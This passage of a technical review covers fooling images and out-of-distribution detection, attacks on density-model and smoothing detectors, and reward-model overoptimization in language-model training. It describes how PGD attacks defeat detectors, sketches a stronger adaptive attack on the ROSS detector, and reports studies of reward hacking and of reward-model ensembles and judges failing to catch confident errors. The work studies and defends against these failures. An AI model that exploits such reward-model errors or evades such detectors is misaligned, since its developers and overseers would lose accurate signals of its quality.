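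A proof that excluded all fooling images would therefore have to define where the familiar images end. CCU does this with density estimates, and it guarantees low confidence on every image beyond a stated distance from the training data, including untested images. Closer to the data, its estimates are too crude to locate the boundary. Béthune and colleagues try to learn the boundary itself, and they prove that a network that perfectly minimized its training loss would score every image outside the boundary as anomalous. The theorem does not establish how close a trained network comes to this ideal, and their certified AUROC again covers only the surroundings of test samples.

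## Density models and random smoothing as detectors

A system can also look for unfamiliar inputs by running a second calculation on each input, without a more robust classifier. One option is to estimate how probable the image itself is. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that this could expose fooling images, but they could not test it because generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images, did not yet scale to a collection like ImageNet. Another option is to add random noise to the input many times and look at how the detector score changes.

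### What Bayes' rule adds to a classifier

Bayes' rule connects the probability of a class with the probability of the image:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / p(image)

Here p(image | class) is the density of the image among all images of that class, and p(image) is its density among all familiar images. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has a density of 10^−10 among cats and 10^−13 among dogs. The probability of "cat" is then 99.9%. A fooling image with densities of 10^−500 and 10^−503 also gets 99.9%, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the two densities.

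An ordinary classifier learns the left-hand side directly, so its output is the same in both cases. A generative model also estimates p(image), which is 10^490 times smaller for the fooling image, so a system could reject that image.

### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

This idea ran into trouble even without an attacker. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow converts an image, in reversible steps, into a list of numbers z that should follow a standard bell curve. It then computes

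log p(image) = log p(z) + log(volume factor)

where the volume factor measures how much the conversion stretches the space around the image. Researchers usually report the result in bits per pixel value, and fewer bits mean a more probable image.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher density to house numbers, which were absent from its training data, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value and the house numbers 2.389, and fewer bits mean higher density. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number was about 10^994 times that of a typical photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained Glow models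 made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs higher than house numbers.

House numbers still scored higher than photographs when Nalisnick and colleagues made the volume factor the same for every image, so that factor can't be the whole cause. It had looked like the cause because, when it varied between images, house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on log p(z), as they should, and came out ahead overall only because of the volume factor.

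Their main explanation is that house numbers vary less. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log density is

−0.92 − v/2

The training data have an average log-density of −1.42, while data with a variance of 0.25 average −1.04 because they stay closer to the peak. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance. The derivation is a rough approximation and covers only the version of Glow with a constant volume factor, but other results fit it. Fading images towards mid-grey raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits.

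That last result is a bad sign for detecting fooling images, some of which are close to a single colour. Gupta and colleagues' search, which changed one pixel at a time, left its images almost entirely black. A density model might assign such an image a higher likelihood than a real photograph, though Nalisnick and colleagues did not test this.

Another explanation is that in many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. If 3,072 values each follow the standard bell curve, the density is highest where every value is 0, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units from that point because there is so much more space at that distance. A typicality test therefore flags an image if its likelihood is far above or below the model's usual value. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses such a test to detect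 house numbers and plain images. An attacker can adapt to the test by using PGD to minimize the difference from the usual value instead of maximizing the likelihood.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that likelihood is the best detector score if OOD data are uniformly distributed. In general, the best score is an image's density among familiar images divided by its density among OOD images, which is the same for every image only if OOD data are uniform. Images of house numbers and images chosen by an attacker are far from uniform, so the proof does not apply to them.

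Newer work often models the density of a network's features instead of the pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that likelihoods computed this way with a diffusion model match the leading detectors. Scale is no longer an obstacle, since *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) uses generative models trained on ImageNet as detectors. Some detectors instead measure how well a diffusion model can restore an image after adding noise to it. However, in *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that diffusion models may restore OOD images at least as well as familiar ones. They raised average AUROC by about six points by also measuring how sensitive the model's inner features are.

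These results are for unaltered images, but a density over features is a function of the pixels, so PGD can follow its gradient. A simple example is the Mahalanobis score, which ranks inputs by their density under Gaussians fitted to the features. Fort's attack made it perform worse than guessing.

### Direct attacks on the likelihood

In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) used PGD to alter CIFAR-10 photographs so that Glow assigned them lower likelihoods. They also retrained the model, either on attacked photographs alone or on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered ones. The table gives the average number of bits per value.

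| Budget | Ordinary training | Attacked photographs | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1/255 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 2/255 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4/255 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8/255 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The ordinary model assigned photographs altered at 8/255 a far lower probability than any input it would normally receive, so a detector based on it would produce many false alarms.

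The opposite attack started from random noise and raised its likelihood. Pope and colleagues described the results at 8/255 as on a par with real photographs, but their example noise image reached 4.2 bits, still worse than the photographs' average of 3.4. They did not report an AUROC, so it is unclear how many such images a detector would accept.

Retraining worked well against the first attack. Pope and colleagues explained why with a single bell curve as the model. Training on attacked examples widens the curve, so the density falls more slowly as an input moves away from the centre, but the density of ordinary examples also drops. The figures for the retrained models cover only attacks on photographs. A wider curve might not help against altered noise, since it also gives more density to distant inputs.

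### One generative model per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built density models into the classifier itself. Their system, ABS (analysis by synthesis), has ten small generative models, each trained on one digit. It classifies an image in three steps:

1. For each digit, search for the picture that the digit's model can draw that best matches the image. The search tries 8,000 random starting points and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.
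2. Give the digit a score based on how closely the picture matches, with a penalty if the model would rarely draw it.
3. Multiply each score by a constant, take its exponential, add a small number η and divide by the total over all ten digits.

The number η makes confidence depend on how probable the image is as well as on which digit fits best, so confidence stays low when no model is likely to generate the image. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on ordinary digits was 90%. Suppose η is 0.0125, and a clear "3" has an exponential of 1 for that digit and almost 0 for the others. The confidence is then 1.0125 / 1.125, or 90%. A noise image might have exponentials of 10^−6 for "3" and 10^−9 for each other digit. Confidence in "3" would be 99.1% without η, but is 10.0% with it.

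Schott and colleagues searched for fooling images by starting from random noise and using gradient ascent to try to reach at least 90% confidence in a chosen digit. An ordinary network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues both reached this level on unrecognizable images, but ABS did not. Adding η to ordinary networks did not help, so ABS's result depended on its generative models. The evidence consists of example images, with no success rate reported.

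ABS is also hard to attack with gradients, because it classifies an image through a search rather than a single pass through a network. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. In tests on altered digits, they estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack that moves an image towards the best picture of a different digit. With a total change of up to 1.5, ABS classified 80% of digits correctly, compared with 35% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 8% for the ordinary network. But when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, ABS classified 8% correctly and the network of Mądry and colleagues 88%. A version of ABS that first turns every pixel black or white classified 77% correctly.

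*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) introduced a better way to estimate the gradient. The attack lets the search in step 1 finish, rewinds it by five steps and runs those steps again, which are few enough to backpropagate through. In tests that mainly involved telling two classes apart, such as threes and fives, it was more effective against ABS than the attack Schott and colleagues had designed. The paper also reports "holes" in generative models used as defences, where a model draws pictures unlike anything in its training data. A hole could make a good starting point for a fooling image, because the model would reproduce the image closely.

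### From digits to photographs

In a preliminary test, ABS was only 54% accurate on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) warned that success on handwritten digits often does not carry over to natural images.

*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a model closely related to diffusion models to compute an image's likelihood under each class. The model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but a PGD attack at 8/255 made it misclassify all 216 test images. The attack was tested on so few images because a single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes. Earlier models had assigned higher likelihoods to meaningless blends of two photographs than to the photographs. This model assigned the blends lower likelihoods, so that flaw does not explain its lack of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues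 suggested that ABS benefits from comparing images pixel by pixel, which works for digits but matches human perception badly for photographs.

Later diffusion classifiers estimate the likelihood with less computation. The method in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) adds noise to an image and removes it once for each class label. The smaller the average error under a label, the higher that class's logit. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) describes these classifiers' measured robustness as the best available against several kinds of attack.

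However, the softmax in these classifiers discards p(image) again. If the errors for cat, dog and bird are 2, 5 and 6, the logits are −2, −5 and −6, and the confidence in "cat" is 93.6%. Errors of 102, 105 and 106 give the same 93.6%, although the model restores the image badly under every label. A system would also have to check the size of the errors to catch fooling images.

Testing such defences properly takes a lot of computation. According to *ADBM* (2024), the original diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation as a method that cleans an image with a diffusion model before an ordinary network classifies it. Both approaches also draw fresh random noise on every run, so an attacker's gradients vary from one run to the next. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which the measured robustness of diffusion-based defences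 fell to 16.8% once this randomness was controlled. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also lists reliance on randomness as a known weakness of the cleaning methods. These tests used altered photographs, which have a correct label, so they do not show how well a diffusion model's likelihood would hold up against a search for fooling images.

### Scoring 25 noisy copies

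Random noise is also the basis of ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026. It works with any existing detector score and an already trained network. The idea is that familiar images should have stable scores when someone adds a little noise, while the scores of OOD images should jump around. ROSS computes its score as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels out of 256.
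2. Compute the original detector score for every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores.
4. Find how far each score is from this median, and take the median of those distances as the spread.
5. Compare the median score with a threshold, S₉₅, which about 95% of familiar images exceed. If the median score is no higher than S₉₅, it is the final score. Otherwise, the final score is

S₉₅ + (median score − S₉₅) × (1 + 0.05 / spread)

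Suppose S₉₅ is 0.80 and there are only five copies. An image with scores of 0.40, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 has a median of 0.90, which the single low score hardly affects, and a spread of 0.02. Its final score is 0.80 + 0.10 × 3.5 = 1.15. An image with scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00 has the same median but a spread of 0.10, so its final score is only 0.95. The threshold is meant for images whose scores are stable but low. If all five copies of an image score 0.30, for example, its final score is 0.30.

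The version that performed best under attack used fDBD as the original score. The table gives its AUROC when PGD altered either the familiar or the OOD images.

| Familiar data | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar lowered | 81.0% | 74.3% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD raised | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar lowered | 64.5% | 57.1% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD raised | 65.4% | 58.5% | 44.7% |

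The two attacks do almost equal damage, whereas their effects on PRO and ODIN, which search in one direction around each input, differ more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fDBD alone had an AUROC of 17.9% when the attack raised OOD scores, so 58.8% is a large improvement, though not far above guessing. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the result is below 50%. ROSS took only about 20% longer than computing softmax confidence once, because a graphics processor can handle the copies together.

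### The price of the noise

The amount of noise controls a trade-off between ordinary and attacked images. The next table is for CIFAR-10, with GEN as the original score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Familiar lowered, 8/255 | OOD raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

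Raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers detection performance by 6.4 points without an attack, but improves it by 35.4 points when the attack raises OOD scores. At 0.25, attacks do little damage only because the detector hardly works even without an attack.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the reward for stability contributes less than the smoothing. With GEN, the median alone had an AUROC of 83.7%, and the full method had 84.7%. With the energy score, AUROC fell from 87.5% for the median alone to 84.4% for the full method. Stoica and colleagues did not report results for the median alone under attack, so it is unknown how much of the robustness comes from the reward.

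The idea behind the reward also failed on larger tasks. Stability alone, used as a detector score, had an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. On the latter two, OOD images tended to have more stable scores than in-distribution images.

The formula also implies that an image's final score exceeds S₉₅ exactly when its median score does. If a system uses S₉₅ as the threshold for handing cases to people, the reward therefore cannot change which images a person sees. The paper reports that the reward lowered FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8% with GEN, but such a change is possible only at a threshold above S₉₅.

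### What the attacks on ROSS tested

The main attack used 40 steps of PGD on the original score, without noise, median or reward. It tests ROSS against an attacker who has the original detector but ignores the defence. Against that attacker, the gains are large and appear with all four original scores tested.

Stoica and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that the original score gives a precise gradient, while an average over noisy copies gives an erratic one. They cited earlier work in which averaging helped an attacker only when the noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.5. They also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS itself, with five samples and a budget of 4/255, but it was weaker than the simpler attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher.

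As with Khan and Krawczyk's adaptive attack on VisA, the weaker result suggests that this attack was poorly optimized. Five samples give a rough estimate of the gradient, and using 500 would cut the random error to a tenth. The median also makes the search harder, because its gradient comes from a single copy, and a small change to the image can change which copy that is. Black-box attacks also failed to lower ROSS's performance reliably at up to 8/255. This is some evidence that misleading gradients are not the whole explanation, but the same random noise affects black-box attacks too.

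To get an OOD image past S₉₅, an attacker needs 13 of its 25 noisy copies to score above S₉₅ and can ignore the reward. A stronger test would start from the result of the simpler attack. At each step it would raise the average score over hundreds of noisy copies, because an average has a smoother gradient than a median. It would run for several hundred steps from several starting points at 8/255, check every candidate with fresh noise and keep the worst result for each image. It would also alter familiar and OOD images together, which the published tests of ROSS did not do. Until someone runs such a test, 59% is an upper estimate of what ROSS can achieve on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

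## Optimizers that find errors in their own learned scores

Fooling inputs can arise even when nobody is attacking the model. Engineers often train a network to predict how good something is, such as a robot design, a protein or a chatbot's answer, and then run a search for whatever the network rates highest. If the network overrates some inputs, the search tends to find them.

The process closely resembles gradient ascent on a classifier, with a design in place of the image and its predicted quality in place of the logit. A bad design with a high predicted quality corresponds to a fooling image. But engineers can build a design and measure its true quality, while a fooling image has no correct class. The search may also be weaker than gradient ascent. For example, a program that picks the highest-scoring of 16 chatbot answers is unlikely to return gibberish, because it can choose only among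 answers the chatbot would plausibly give.

Selection alone inflates the ratings. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true quality of 5, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated design will have a predicted quality of about 8.2. This is harmless if all the designs are equally good, but it does harm when the search moves away from the training data to designs that the predictor rates higher than the starting ones but that are actually worse.

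### Designs optimized against a predictor

In offline model-based optimization, the program has a fixed set of past designs with measured qualities and cannot test new ones during the search. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on seven such tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score is the true quality of the best one, averaged over eight trials. The table shows the scores of plain gradient ascent on five of the tasks, with a single predictor and with an ensemble of predictors.

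| Task | Best training design | One predictor | Ensemble average | Ensemble minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

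For the Ant robot, the best of 128 optimized designs was about half as good as a design already in the training data. Ensembles reduced this shortfall but did not eliminate it. However, plain gradient ascent on a learned predictor worked well on the superconductor and DNA tasks.

The remedy proposed by Trabucco and colleagues, conservative objective models (COMs), runs the search during training:

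1. Start from a training design and take 50 gradient steps that raise its predicted quality.
2. Adjust the network to lower its prediction for the resulting design and raise its prediction for training designs, while still fitting the measured qualities.
3. Repeat with other training designs.

The network minimizes

½ × (average squared prediction error) + α × (average prediction for optimized designs − average prediction for training designs)

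If the predictions average 9 for optimized designs and 5 for training designs, an α of 0.5 adds 2 to the loss. The network can reduce this penalty by lowering its predictions for the optimized designs. ACET trains classifiers in a similar way.

The final search also starts from a training design and takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region that training has covered. Trabucco and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if α is large enough, the predictions for designs found this way do not exceed the designs' true quality on average, though an individual design can still be overrated. COMs was the only method that beat the best training design on all seven tasks. Its normalized average score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble average and 0.750 for a single predictor. On the DNA task it scored 0.945, slightly less than plain gradient ascent, so caution can lower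 the score when the predictor is already good enough.

Unfamiliar designs are still the central difficulty in this field, according to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026). *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error, and argues that accurate predictions on the available data are not enough. Some newer methods avoid searching against a predictor. *ROOT* (2025), for example, trains a generative model to turn low-value designs into high-value ones.

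*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* describes a search that randomly altered protein sequences to raise the confidence of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's structure. The researchers tried to make 150 of the designs in bacteria, all with scores above 0.7 on two confidence measures. Almost none produced a significant amount of soluble protein, and none of the few marginal cases had the intended structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, and compared them to the unrealistic images that result from optimizing against image classifiers.

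They kept the predicted shapes but used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them. They then checked a few dozen sequences per shape with AlphaFold2, compared with hundreds of evaluations in the original search, so there was less opportunity to exploit AlphaFold2's errors. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* describes the same procedure as a way to rescue failed designs. *AlphaDesign*, which presents a later system that also optimizes against AlphaFold, reports that such redesign was still crucial.

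### Language models and learned rewards

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers can generate n answers and return the one with the highest reward (best-of-n), or use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search gets stronger. Because human ratings are expensive, they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the small models and tracked the large model's score as their measure of true quality.

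True quality first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original chatbot's. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score is 0.99 at n = 16, peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiment. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

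Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Penalizing KL divergence had only the effect of stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

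*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for it.

### Disagreement as a detector

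One way to make the search more cautious is to train several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. Disagreement then works as an out-of-distribution detector inside the optimizer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the average;
- the lowest score (worst-case optimization);
- the average minus λ times the variance.

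Suppose five models give an answer the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The first rule gives the average, 2, and the second gives the lowest score, −2. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. An answer that all five models score at 1.5 would rank below this one under the first rule but above it under the other two. But if all five models score an answer at 3, every rule gives 3, whether or not the answer is good.

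Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n up to 12,500 answers, true quality never declined under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it declined under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

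When Coste and colleagues optimized the plain average of the models' scores, the variance between those scores grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. With noisy labels and a penalty on the variance, it grew by only about 20%, so the penalty kept the search away from answers on which the models disagreed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores differed more once a chatbot had been optimized against one of them. Ensembles of models with different pretraining were the most robust. In a summarization test with best-of-n, summaries chosen using these ensembles beat the original model's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3%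 for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

But all members of the ensemble shared some errors. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers that contained lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data contained them. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The ensemble did not penalize these habits because all its members rewarded them, just as all three image classifiers in the earlier ensemble gave some fooling images the same wrong label.

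Eisenstein and colleagues explained that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. They said that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there. The synthetic tests by Coste and colleagues may have contained fewer of these shared errors because a single model defined true quality.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules approximate one formula:

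−β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, this formula gives 1.78 when β is 10, close to the average, and −1.84 when β is 0.1, close to the minimum. The variance penalty is an intermediate case that is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. If all five scores are 3, the result is 3 for every β, so a better formula cannot make up for a poor uncertainty estimate, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.

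*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation from the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Suppose three models score an answer 8, 8 and 9. Its true quality could be 8, with errors of 0, 0 and 1, or 3, with errors of 5, 5 and 6. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

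They also proved that, apart from a constant for each question, the winning answer's average score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v × ln K) in expectation, where K is the number of answers searched and v describes how widely the average error varies. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this bound by 73%. Adding models lowers v only to the extent that their errors are independent. In one audit, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If additional models were correlated to the same degree, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent models.

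Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single reward model did on average. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores was clearly better than averaging them.

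A distance measure can flag an answer even when all the reward models give it similar scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward for answers whose features lie far from those of the original chatbot's answers, using a distance similar to the Mahalanobis score. But the optimizer searches for answers with a high reward and a small penalty, much as an adaptive attack does. Such attacks defeat the Mahalanobis score on images, but a language model has less freedom than an attacker who can change every pixel, so the penalty may be harder to evade.

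### Whether asking for help is enough

One view is that a system is adequately protected if it asks for help when it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that an agent that learns only by trial and error cannot know which untried action would be disastrous, so it needs a supervisor it can ask. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans pessimistically and becomes more likely to defer to a mentor when the mentor might achieve much more. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks when a situation is unlike its past experience. It provably performs nearly as well as its mentor, even when some errors are irreparable, and asks less often over time.

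These results depend on assumptions that a neural network may not satisfy. The 2025 agent has a measure of how similar two situations are, and assumes that what it has learned carries over between similar ones. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) guarantees that a mentor takes over the first time a simply described catastrophic event occurs, but no computer can run the agent exactly as defined. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls for AI judges to seek guidance when they need it, but notes that language models do not reliably report their own uncertainty.

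The opposing view is that search selects the cases in which a system is confident but wrong. Suppose a reward model confidently overrates one answer in 1,000 and rates it above all the good ones. A random answer has a 0.1% chance of being such a case, but the highest-rated of 1,000 random answers has a 63% chance. The system would return that answer without asking anyone, because the model is confident in its rating.

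*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of deferral directly. Its reward model compares two answers and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair is from its training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower model. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks, with 42.5% of comparisons sent to the judge on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the style of the answers tends to mislead reward models.

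| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Random pairs to judge | Uncertain pairs to judge | All pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 44.9% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random, so the uncertainty estimate was informative. But the gap between the last two columns, 13.6 points on the hard part, comes from pairs on which the reward model was confident, since the judge decided all the others in both cases. An optimizer could exploit the same weakness by changing an answer's style, and the system would never check the result.

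Deferring to the judge also helped during reinforcement learning. The trained chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons went to it. Sending it a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons gave 28.5%. Xu and colleagues made one training pass over about 20,000 prompts and did not track how often the reward model was confidently wrong during training, so the gain does not show that deferral would still help under much stronger optimization.

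*Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) used a network to predict the performance of aircraft wing shapes, with a 90% confidence interval for each prediction. In one case, the intervals were much wider for shapes that only seemed good, and the optimizer avoided those shapes. In another, the intervals were less well calibrated and the optimizer accepted some misleading shapes, but taking uncertainty into account still improved the result.
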